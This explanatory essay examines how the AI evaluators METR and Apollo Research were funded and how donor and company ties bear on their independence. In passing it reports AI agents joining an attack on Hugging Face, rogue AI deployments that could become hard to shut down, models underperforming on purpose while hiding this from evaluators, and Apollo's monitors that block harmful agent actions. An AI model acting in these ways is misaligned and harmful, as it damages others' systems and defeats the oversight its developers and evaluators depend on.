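Other plans for evaluators may be missing because METR and Apollo succeeded. In 2023, a researcher who wanted to test models for dangerous abilities could apply to ARC Evals, and a donor who wanted such tests could give to it. Apollo's founders went ahead anyway, but they felt they had to explain how their group would differ from ARC Evals. Others may have decided that the field already had enough evaluators. Refusals by donors would suggest that money was scarce, while plans dropped because METR already existed would suggest that somebody else could have taken Barnes's place.

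## How the two groups were funded once established

METR expanded its funding beyond its original donors mainly by finding new ones, while Apollo became a company. On 9 October 2024, METR announced that donors in the Audacious Project had contributed about $38 million to Canary, its joint project with RAND, and that about $17 million of this was for METR. Fifteen months later, Apollo said it had raised money from venture capital investors.

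### How the Audacious Project chooses

Inside Philanthropy's *Inside The Audacious Project* (2023) describes how the project made its choices the year before METR's grant.

1. More than 1,000 nonprofits submit ideas. Some use a public form, and others come in through donors, partners or a group of experts who look for candidates.
2. Staff ask about 75 of them for full applications. They check each group's finances, references and assumptions, visit in person, and consult expert reviewers.
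3. The donors comment on a list of about 20.
4. Eight to ten finalists prepare an investment document and record a talk in the style of a TED conference.
5. The donors meet for two and a half days. Each decides which finalists to support and how much to give.

Donors in the Audacious Project each decide what to fund, rather than paying into a pool that a manager spends. The $38 million for Canary is the sum of those separate decisions. METR's announcement names some of the Audacious Project's members but doesn't say which of them chose to fund Canary.

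These decisions were not fully independent, because the donors heard the same pitch and relied on the same checks. If one donor had dropped out at the meeting, another could have given more, but METR would have lost all of them if the staff had rejected Canary when they had 75 applications.

Most of the project's 40 or so backers were billionaires, and the groups they chose in 2023 worked on problems such as overfishing, foster care and criminal records. So METR had to persuade donors who mostly gave to other causes.

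### How large the grant was

METR calls the $17 million from Audacious its "first institutional-scale funding". It was about five times the $3.5 million in 2023 grants that named ARC Evals.

The difference is smaller per year. Canary's published plan ran to 2027, and $17 million over three years is about $5.7 million a year, or roughly 70 percent of METR's spending in 2024. METR would still have needed other donors. The payments may have been spread over a longer period, since the five 2023 awards for which Inside Philanthropy gives a length ran for five to seven years. On that schedule, METR would have received $2.4 million to $3.4 million a year, no more than ARC Evals was awarded in 2023.

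According to Inside Philanthropy, Audacious Project awards are always unrestricted and last several years. METR could therefore hire people without first raising money for the following year's salaries.

### What METR received in 2024

METR's only published tax return, which ProPublica summarizes, covers 2024. METR reported $13.6 million in contributions and $8.2 million in spending, and it ended the year with $5.4 million in net assets.

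METR can't have counted the whole $17 million as income in 2024, because its contributions from all sources were smaller than that. Those contributions probably included the $4.5 million that ARC appears to have transferred when the two groups separated. METR's net assets at the end of the year equal its surplus for the year to the dollar, so it started the year with nothing on its books and would have counted any transfer from ARC as income. Without the $4.5 million, METR raised about $9.1 million that year from the Audacious donors and everyone else combined.

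The early grants were therefore probably still important two years after Barnes started. If ARC had passed nothing on and METR had spent the same amount, METR would have ended 2024 with about $900,000, which would have covered less than six weeks of spending. Without ARC's money, though, METR would more likely have hired fewer people or asked its new donors to pay sooner.

### Asking for more in 2025

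In its 2025 appeal for donations, METR tied its hiring to its fundraising and explained why it needed such expensive staff. It said AI companies' arguments that their models were safe increasingly depended on details of how they had trained them, so it had to employ people who could follow research on training closely.

One reader replied that METR did great work but was probably not the best choice for individual donors. Many grantmaking organizations can give only, or mainly, to ordinary charities, so an individual who can also give to groups that lobby might do more good by funding them. This argument makes sense only if institutions will reliably support METR, and a group can run short of money if too many donors assume this.

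The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), whose 2023 grant had been the largest for ARC Evals, gave METR much less in 2025. Its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists $548,000 for METR from Tallinn. METR had already received $120,000 of this. The other $428,000 was a matching pledge, which Tallinn pays only as other people donate.

SFF's pledges can match outside money at different rates. If Tallinn pays one dollar for each outside dollar, METR has to raise $428,000 elsewhere to collect the full pledge. If he pays three dollars, it has to raise about $143,000, and if he pays 50 cents, $856,000. SFF's list doesn't include METR's rate. Applicants who agreed to such pledges scored higher in SFF's algorithm, which counted the outside money they would have to attract. SFF said it wanted to bring in more kinds of donors and make groups less dependent on its own process.

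METR's share of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's (SFF's) recommendations fell from about 16 percent in the first round of 2023 to 1.6 percent in 2025, but SFF's recommenders would have given it more if they had had a larger budget. SFF's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) calculated that METR would have received $220,000 more if they had had another $5 million to distribute. With another $15 million, it would have received $1.21 million more, the largest increase for any group on the list.

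This is unusually direct evidence that some of METR's funding was replaceable by 2025. If another donor had withdrawn, the recommenders might have moved money to METR from other groups. But even with the extra $1.21 million, SFF's total would have been about a tenth of what the Audacious donors gave, enough to fill a small gap but not to replace them.

### The $71 million

On 14 August 2026, METR announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments over the previous six months. It planned to spend the money on measuring what AI agents can do, tracking whether AI systems were speeding up their own development, testing the systems that monitor agents, assessing risks at AI companies and investigating incidents. METR's summary of the announcement doesn't include the donors' names, the number of years the commitments cover or any conditions on them.

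A funding commitment may be paid out over several years or depend on conditions like those in SFF's pledge, so the figures published for METR measure different things.

| Period | Amount | What the figure measures |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $3.5 million | Grants announced for ARC Evals by name |
| 2024 | $13.6 million | Contributions on METR's tax return, probably including ARC's transfer |
| October 2024 | About $17 million | METR's share of the Audacious funding, paid over an unstated period |
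| 2025 | $120,000 | Money METR had already received from SFF |
| 2025 | $428,000 | SFF's pledge, payable only if others give |
| Six months to August 2026 | About $71 million | Commitments |

These amounts can't be added together because some of the Audacious money is probably included in the 2024 contributions and some of the $71 million may renew earlier support.

How much METR can grow on the $71 million depends on how long the money has to last. It would provide about $24 million a year over three years, nearly three times what METR spent in 2024, or about $10 million a year over seven years, about 23 percent more than its 2024 spending.

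METR apparently had plenty of money even before this announcement. According to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*, Barnes had earlier told Business Insider that METR had raised substantial funding but was struggling to hire enough researchers. METR then had around 35 employees. If each cost $500,000 a year, including computing and other expenses, $71 million would last about four years.

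This may not contradict the 2025 appeal, because donations can help METR hire by letting it pay more. METR's job postings in 2026 offered up to $503,000. In 2024, none of the staff listed on its tax return earned more than about $275,000, even including benefits and pay from a related organization, presumably ARC. Donors probably made the higher offers possible. If METR still couldn't find enough people at those salaries, further donations would have done less to help it grow than a year earlier.

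Writing to its donors, METR credited both their support and strong interest from candidates for its hiring in the spring of 2026. It recruited from top PhD programs, gave permanent jobs to some of its contractors and hired an experienced chief operating officer.

### Who gives to METR now

In 2023, the published grants for ARC Evals came from Tallinn, the Future of Life Institute and a Longview fund. SFF and Longview are still on the list of supporters that METR publishes, but it now includes several other kinds of donor:

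- general foundations, including the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation and Schmidt Sciences
- people in business and finance, such as Dylan Field, who co-founded the design-software company Figma, and individuals from the trading firm Jane Street
- the UK's AI Security Institute
- Effektiv Spenden, a German charity that runs pooled funds.

METR also earns a small part of its income from a contract to advise the European AI Office on how to assess the risk of losing control of AI systems.

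METR's current supporters probably decide more independently of one another than Tallinn and the Future of Life Institute did in 2023. A German charity, a British government institute and an American foundation are less likely to refuse METR for the same reason, although they may all have noticed the same publicity.

METR doesn't say how much each supporter gives, so one of them could still provide most of the money. Even then, METR could probably survive losing that supporter. If a donor who had promised half of the $71 million withdrew, METR would still have commitments worth more than four times its 2024 spending. ARC, by contrast, would have had about three months' money left at the end of 2023 without its SFF grants.

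Matching conditions could make the loss worse. If donor B has promised to match donor A's gift dollar for dollar and A withdraws, METR loses both gifts unless it finds another donor whose money B will match. Funding from many donors can therefore be less secure than it looks, even if each donor decided independently to give.

### Why Apollo became a company

Apollo Research had told its philanthropic funders from the start that it might become a company. When it announced the change in January 2026, Apollo said that demand for its evaluations and safety research was growing quickly and would be hard to meet as a nonprofit. It also thought safety research was far behind where it needed to be and would have to grow substantially. It expected AI safety to become a big market and wanted to help shape it.

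Growing demand doesn't fully explain Apollo's need for investors, because it was already selling work to governments and AI companies while Rethink Priorities was its fiscal sponsor. A nonprofit can't sell shares, so it has to pay for a new product out of donations, loans or its own income, while a company can raise the money from investors before it has many customers. Apollo might have felt less need for investors if it had found enough of the large recurring donors it was looking for in 2024, though it gave growth, not a shortage of donations, as its reason.

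The venture capital firm 50Y led Apollo's first investment round. Nine other investors took part, including Juniper Ventures, Macroscopic Ventures and the entrepreneur Bryan Johnson. Apollo didn't publish the amount but said the round was oversubscribed, meaning investors offered more money than it accepted, so it could have replaced at least some of the investors it chose. Apollo also said its investors understood and supported its mission, so the round doesn't show that investors interested only in profit would have funded the same work.

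### What Apollo's donors had paid for

The new company bought intellectual property from the nonprofit, and donors had funded much of the research behind it. The company paid a price set by an outside firm, so its investors did not get the donor-funded work for free.

The nonprofit now has that money and whatever else it had left. Apollo hadn't settled the nonprofit's future when it announced the change, but it said the remaining funds would go toward the nonprofit's mission, which might include research on scheming or policy work on loss of control. Apollo didn't publish the price, so outsiders can't judge whether it was fair or how much the nonprofit has to spend.

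Apollo also reserved some of the company's board seats for "mission directors", who must be independent of the company and its funders and may put Apollo's mission ahead of other considerations. The board had three seats in January 2026, and one went to the first mission director, Daniel Kokotajlo. If the board grows to six, the sixth seat will also be a mission seat. Mission directors would then still hold a third of the seats, so the other directors could outvote them on any question decided by a simple majority. Apollo said it was still working on further safeguards and didn't mention a veto.

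### Donors and investors at the same time

Apollo still relies on philanthropy for some of its governance work and research. It also won a grant from the AI Safety Fund, set up by four large AI companies, Tallinn and several foundations. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*, 11 projects chosen from more than 100 proposals shared just over $5 million, an average of about $460,000 each.

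Apollo's project was to build "black box" monitors, which look for signs of scheming in an AI agent's actions rather than inside the model. The company later chose agent monitoring for its first product. The grant may therefore have paid for research that also helped the business, although the fund's description doesn't connect the two.

Apollo Research's *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) describes the product, Watcher. One part identifies and blocks harmful actions by coding agents as they happen, and the other lets a customer review past failures. Apollo had three people in a new San Francisco office, wanted at least ten there by the end of the year, and planned to open a Washington office in June.

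So far, becoming a company does not seem to have pushed Apollo from basic research toward audits. Four months after the change, the first priority of Apollo's scheming research was to learn whether and why future models would scheme, because tests of current models can't answer that. Evaluations had become the second priority.

But the update came soon after the change, and it doesn't show how Apollo divides its money between research and the product. Donors may be paying for the basic research while investors pay for Watcher. If so, Apollo would still need philanthropy for the work that customers don't want to buy, even if Watcher does well.

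### Does later success show that the first donors were replaceable?

METR's long list of supporters in 2026 doesn't show whether another donor would have stepped in if Tallinn had refused in 2023, because the early grants may have paid for the work that later persuaded the others to give.

METR's later support is only weak evidence that other donors would have replaced its first ones, as a calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose someone starts out thinking there is a 50 percent chance that replacements were available. Suppose also that METR had a 90 percent chance of winning wide support by 2026 if they were available from the start, and an 80 percent chance if they weren't but the early grants let it build a good record. Learning that METR does have wide support would then raise the person's estimate only from 50 percent to 0.45 ÷ (0.45 + 0.40), or about 53 percent.

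METR's record better explains the Audacious grant. According to the Audacious Project's *Is your idea audacious?*, applicants should have a proven concept, past success and an established organization behind them, and past projects have had annual budgets of at least $2 million. ARC as a whole spent only about $1.4 million in 2022, so its new evaluation project would have been a very unlikely choice that year.

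The Audacious Project also said it expected Canary to succeed because of METR's early independent evaluations, its credibility with AI companies and its software, which the UK government's institute was already using. METR had none of these when Barnes left OpenAI in 2022, so donors could not have funded it for those reasons then.

SFF's $3.2 million grant came after ARC Evals had tested GPT-4 and Claude, so it contributed to only part of the group's record.

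The Audacious grant may have attracted other donors. The Audacious Project's *How bold funding fuels lasting change* claims that for every $10 million its donors commit, projects later raise more than $9 million elsewhere on average. At that rate, METR's $17 million would have led to roughly $15 million more, far less than the $71 million it announced in 2026. The Audacious Project also picks groups already likely to raise money, so even the $15 million would not all be due to its grant.

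Donors also had new reasons to care about AI by 2026. That July, hundreds of OpenAI's agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and METR helped investigate. Some donors may have given because the danger had become easier to believe. If so, their gifts would be weak evidence of whether they would have funded METR in the first donors' place, or of how much its early work had impressed them.

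The case that funders were replaceable is somewhat stronger for Apollo than for METR. Several of Manifund's regrantors wanted to support Apollo before it had published anything, so they can't have been responding to its record as an organization. But their budgets were small. The investors of 2026 were paying for a product that monitors coding agents and for a company that had already worked with OpenAI. They might not have invested in 2023, when far fewer businesses used coding agents, even if the same founders had asked.

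### What evidence could settle it

Donors' and founders' records from 2022 and 2023 would be the most useful evidence. If METR asked the Packard Foundation for money in 2023, was refused, and received it two years later, something that happened in between must have mattered. If Packard offered money in 2023 and METR turned it down because SFF had already given enough, a replacement funder was available. If nobody asked, Packard's later support is very weak evidence either way.

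It would also help to know what METR's newer supporters were funding in 2023. A foundation that gave large grants to unproven AI safety groups that year might well have supported a new evaluator, but one that only ever gives to established organizations probably wouldn't have.

A comparison with evaluators that started in 2025 or 2026 could help show whether METR raised $71 million because of its record or because donors became more interested in the whole field. Donor interest has probably grown if new groups with no publications now raise money easily from the same donors, but METR's record is the better explanation if those groups struggle.

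If SFF still has its recommenders' estimates from the first round of 2023, it could run the algorithm again without one recommender, or without the Future of Life Institute's money, and see how much ARC Evals would have received. This would show how much of the $3.2 million depended on one person's opinion or one funder's money, though it would miss the discussions that a different panel would have had. SFF made a similar calculation of what larger budgets would have meant for METR in 2025.

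## Funders' ties to AI companies and the evaluators' independence

Some early donors to METR and Apollo had also invested in Anthropic, one of the first two companies to let ARC Evals test its models. One of ARC Evals' advisers was a leader of Open Philanthropy and the husband of Anthropic's president.

Even if the groups could not have started without their donors, that would not show whether these ties affected their findings. A donor can pay an evaluator's whole budget without influencing any of its tests, and an adviser who gives no money can still influence many.

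### Karnofsky's roles

In 2023, ARC Evals named Holden Karnofsky as one of its two advisers on the same web page that listed Anthropic and OpenAI as its partners. The page did not mention that his wife, Daniela Amodei, was Anthropic's president. *Holden Karnofsky*, a short biography written after ARC Evals became METR, discloses the marriage and his financial interest in Anthropic and OpenAI through his wife. METR did not pay him for his advice.

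Karnofsky wrote about the conflict online. He said his wife had made a legally non-binding pledge to donate 80 percent of her Anthropic shares but had not pledged any of her OpenAI shares. He didn't think selling the Anthropic shares would make him impartial, because he would still be married to the company's president. He also wrote that he would pause AI development if it were up to him, and that the policies he argued for would mostly lower the value of the shares, if they affected it at all.

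These statements make personal profit a less likely motive. But people who plan to give shares away can give more if the price rises, and most people want their spouse's work to succeed.

By August 2025, Karnofsky worked at Anthropic on the design of its Responsible Scaling Policy, according to Clearer Thinking's podcast page *The most important century* (2025). METR, then called ARC Evals, had proposed policies of this kind two years earlier. In October 2025, METR published a review of an Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by its models, while Karnofsky, one of METR's early advisers, was helping to write Anthropic's safety policy. Even if he had never gone to Anthropic, METR would have had some reason to want such policies to succeed, because the idea was partly its own.

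### Donors with shares in Anthropic

Anthropic (2021) announced that it had raised $124 million in its Series A round. Jaan Tallinn led the round and Dustin Moskovitz took part, according to AI Business' *Eleven OpenAI Employees Break Off to Establish Anthropic, Raise $124 Million* (2021). Tallinn invested again in the next round. Anthropic said that Sam Bankman-Fried, the chief executive of FTX, led that round.

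Every funder with a published grant to ARC in 2022 was an Anthropic investor or had ties to one. Tallinn was an investor himself, Moskovitz backed Open Philanthropy, and Bankman-Fried ran the company behind the FTX Foundation. Open Philanthropy and Tallinn also supplied most of Apollo's early published grants. ARC's unpublished donors may not have had such ties.

The overlap may simply reflect how few rich people in 2021 thought advanced AI was dangerous enough to spend large sums on. Those who did might have backed both a company that promised to build it carefully and charities that would check such companies. But whatever his reason for buying the shares, an investor in Anthropic can lose money if an evaluator finds that its models are dangerous. He might also gain from a harsh finding about OpenAI, its main rival.

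Barnes probably still owned her OpenAI shares while her team was testing GPT-4. Even with her pledge to give most of them away, the shares were a more direct conflict of interest for that test than any donor's investment in Anthropic.

The future budget of Coefficient Giving, a large funder, may also depend on the AI companies. The technology news site TNW reported that Coefficient's projected spending on AI safety assumes that Anthropic and OpenAI complete their planned stock market listings. TNW had not verified the projected amount, which Coefficient presented as a model's output rather than a commitment. METR doesn't name Coefficient among its current supporters, so this possible dependence matters more to other groups, such as Redwood Research, which Coefficient awarded about $36.6 million in November 2025.

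### What Open Philanthropy's rules required

Open Philanthropy had a policy for handling conflicts like Karnofsky's. According to its published summary, staff who investigate grants must list the relationships and financial interests that could affect their work, and update the list at least once a year. The legal team then decides what to do about each serious conflict. It may remove the investigator from the case, ask for an independent reviewer, or tell the investigator to inform the other people who approve the grant.

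One of the policy's examples is an employee whose spouse is an executive at an organization that receives a grant. Karnofsky's case was less direct, because his wife helped run a company that the recipient was testing. The policy's definition of a conflict still includes his case, since it covers gains for family members and even the appearance of unfairness. If he was already an officer of ARC in 2022, he also had a more ordinary conflict, because he was helping to run a charity that his employer was funding.

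Open Philanthropy does not appear to have said publicly whether Karnofsky took part in its decisions about ARC. The summary doesn't discuss individual grants, and the surviving copy is from 2025, so the rules it describes may have been different when ARC received its money. Karnofsky later wrote that Open Philanthropy would benefit from less ambiguity about his role in its funding decisions, especially given his marriage.

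### How influence could work without instructions

Critics can question METR's independence without claiming that any donor told it what to write. *EA as a Moloch nobody chose* argues that effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to give money where it will do the most good, steered people who cared about AI safety toward companies such as Anthropic, which then made some of them rich. Their money is now returning to EA organizations, including some that evaluate those companies. These organizations are used to asking whether their work is cost-effective, but they may find it harder to notice that their donors' interests have influenced what they count as cost-effective.

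For ARC Evals, the argument is mostly about which questions the group chose to ask. In 2023 ARC Evals said it aimed to assess risks accurately rather than advocate for faster or slower AI progress. Under the voluntary standards it was considering, a company could have kept building more capable models if it took enough precautions. Someone with no ties to the companies might have asked whether the companies should be building these systems at all, or gone straight to lawmakers.

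One participant in an online discussion with Karnofsky warned that self-regulation by AI companies could mainly serve to keep governments away. The participant thought conflicts of interest usually work through bias and self-deception rather than conscious reasoning. If so, METR's research as a whole could be too narrow even if every report it publishes is accurate.

That is a serious objection because METR can't answer it by pointing to the quality of its tests. But Barnes wanted lawmakers to make the finished standards mandatory, which is hard to reconcile with a plan to keep governments away. A group trying to make AI companies look safe would also be unlikely to choose self-copying models as its main subject.

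A shared circle of former OpenAI colleagues could have influenced the group even without donors. Another commenter cited Open Philanthropy's grants and Karnofsky's marriage, and wrote that METR could not accurately be called independent of Anthropic. But the commenter also couldn't think of any organization better placed to evaluate the company's models.

### Findings the companies had reason to dislike

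METR has published results unfavorable to AI companies' shareholders. Its *June August 2025 progress report* (2025) describes a randomized trial in which experienced open-source developers took 19 percent longer to finish tasks when they could use AI tools, but thought the tools had made them faster. METR described this as a snapshot of early-2025 tools in one setting. Its later survey of 349 technical workers was more favorable to AI tools, with the median respondent saying they had made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, but METR gave reasons to be skeptical of that figure.

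The trial is fairly good evidence that investors among the donors weren't controlling what METR published. It's weaker evidence about pressure from AI companies, because developers could use tools already on sale, which METR didn't need anyone's permission to test.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* is a better test of independence, since it required the cooperation of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR found small rogue deployments plausible. It judged that AI agents couldn't yet have made them very hard to shut down, but expected such deployments to become considerably harder to stop within months.

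If donors had influenced METR to protect their investments, one would expect it to have treated Anthropic more gently than its rivals. Of the seven reviews and investigations that METR lists separately from its tests of particular models, four are about Anthropic alone and two about OpenAI alone, so METR hasn't ignored Anthropic. But Anthropic agreed to all four, and their titles don't show how severe the conclusions were.

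The 2026 report can't settle this either, because METR tried not to invite comparisons between the companies on safety or capabilities. Leaving out comparisons helps whichever company would have ranked worst, and readers don't know whether that was Anthropic. A researcher could learn more by comparing METR's conclusions with those the UK government's AI Security Institute reached about the same models.

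METR said that its relationships with the companies had affected the report. It let any company withdraw without public notice, objected to removals the companies requested only when it had fairly strong reasons, and sometimes dropped an unflattering claim that it couldn't solidly defend and that mattered little to its main conclusions. METR stood by those conclusions. This is the clearest published evidence that outside interests affected either group's work, and the pressure came from the companies METR was assessing, not its donors.

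### How METR's rule on gifts changed

METR refuses payment from AI companies. It also says that it tries to reduce its conflicts of interest and that, when it reports on the companies, it discloses any that remain. Having many donors also makes it easier for METR to refuse one who asks for something improper.

Gifts from AI companies' employees are harder to classify, since an employee may just want to support AI safety. In its 2025 appeal, METR was open to donations from individual employees if they were not senior decision-makers and if such gifts together made up less than half of its funding. The limit was loose, because employees as a group could still have become METR's largest source of money.

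By 2026 METR no longer accepted these gifts. It now tells donors that it can't take donations made "by or at the direction of" employees of frontier AI companies, which would also exclude money that an employee asked a charitable fund to send. The page with this rule is undated but mentions the Frontier Risk Report, published on 19 May 2026, so METR was using the stricter rule at some point after that date. It could have adopted the rule earlier.

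METR doesn't explain there why it changed the rule. One likely reason is that the possible gifts had become much larger, as the title of Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* suggests. By then, METR was also reviewing Anthropic's risk reports, and its other fundraising was going well enough that it could better afford to refuse money.

The published rule still leaves a gap, because it covers employees but not investors. METR would have to refuse $1,000 from a junior engineer at Anthropic, yet it accepts money that Tallinn, an early investor in the company, gives through the Survival and Flourishing Fund. His 2025 pledge was small compared with METR's other funding, so the gap matters less than it would have in 2023. But if the rule is meant to exclude money from people who profit when an AI company does well, METR should be at least as concerned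 about an early investor as about an engineer.

### Why Apollo asks to be paid

Apollo takes almost the opposite approach to payment. Its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) argues that companies should pay evaluators fairly, as in larger and older industries. Apollo presents this as the best arrangement until the field is mature enough to make other options promising.

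| | METR | Apollo |
|---|---|---|
| Payment for evaluating a company's models | Refuses it | Generally asks for a fair market price |
| Payment that depends on the result | Refuses all payment | Refuses it |
| Grants or investments from companies it evaluates | Refuses them | Refuses them |
| Gifts from those companies' employees | Refuses them | Not mentioned in its norms |
| Staff with a financial interest in the company | Reduces conflicts where possible and discloses the rest | Keeps them out of the evaluation |

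Charging a fair price has an advantage over accepting favors, because both sides know what the company has bought. If Apollo's fee doesn't depend on the result, the company can't pay more for a favorable report.

Even after Apollo has earned its fee for an evaluation, the company can decide whether to hire it again. If the company paid $400,000 for each evaluation and a harsh report lowered the chance of another contract from 90 percent to 60 percent, that report would reduce Apollo's expected revenue by $120,000 (30 percent of $400,000). Apollo could reduce this pressure by having many customers, but only a few companies build the most advanced models.

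Apollo's monitoring tools add to the problem. In January 2026, Apollo Research said it would keep evaluating models for frontier AI companies while offering the tools first to companies at the forefront of building or using AI agents. Apollo could therefore sell tools to a company whose models it evaluates. The published norms forbid grants and investments from such a company, but not product sales to it.

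Apollo received a grant from the AI Safety Fund, which large AI companies partly finance. The fund is a separate body, so the grant may be consistent with Apollo's rule against taking grants from companies it evaluates. Still, when companies give through an intermediary, a donor list can make an organization look more independent than it is.

Apollo's public statements haven't become noticeably milder since it took on investors. In September 2026, Hobbhahn told the US Senate that tools for detecting misaligned AI were getting worse. This may have been unwelcome to AI companies, but it also gave them a reason to buy more of what Apollo sells.

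### Access that donors cannot buy

*Who Funds the Watchdogs* argues that METR's broader funding shifted its dependence from donors to the AI companies, which can withdraw access to unreleased models whenever they like.

METR lists 22 assessments published between March 2023 and September 2026. It marks 19 as partnerships with the companies and three as having no company involvement. All three cover models from DeepSeek or Qwen, Chinese developers that let anyone download their models. The list includes no assessment of an American company's models done without that company's involvement.

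METR could replace free tokens more easily than access. If a realistic test costs $10,000 to run and METR runs it 100 times, the total is $1 million, which METR could probably now pay from donations. In 2022, that would have been most of a year's spending for all of ARC. METR also uses free tokens for its general research and engineering, so a company that withdrew them would disrupt more than the tests of its own models.

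A company can also affect a result by limiting what evaluators see. Some models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer, and Barnes told 80,000 Hours that hiding it makes a good evaluation harder. If a model decides to do badly on purpose, its reasoning may reveal this, but an evaluator who sees only the answer could mistake it for a lack of ability. For the 2026 risk report, the four companies let METR read the full reasoning of their best internal models.

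The companies also gave up some control over publication. Under earlier agreements, METR had to submit certain evaluation reports to them for approval. In 2026 METR needed their approval only to disclose their private information, not to publish the report as a whole. But METR first gave each company a private report, and a company could still withdraw at that stage. If a fifth company had joined and then withdrawn after reading its private report, the public report would have covered four companies, and readers might never have known about the fifth.

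Barnes has described how the need for trust can make people cautious. When she left OpenAI, she signed an agreement not to disparage the company. She wrote that, as far as she could recall, fear of financial penalties hadn't affected her decisions, and that she had assumed reasonable, factual criticism was still allowed. But she wanted a reputation for keeping agreements, partly so that AI companies would trust her with confidential information. She added that she and many other researchers had felt unable to share their criticisms honestly outside a small circle.

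The evaluators are now asking for much more access. In September 2026, Apollo Research argued that tests of a finished model could not have caught problems like those behind the attack on Hugging Face, because the problems arose earlier in development. It wants evaluators to work inside the companies with the same access as employees. Evaluators would see far more this way, but they would also have far more to lose if a company ended the arrangement, unless a contract or law guaranteed their access.
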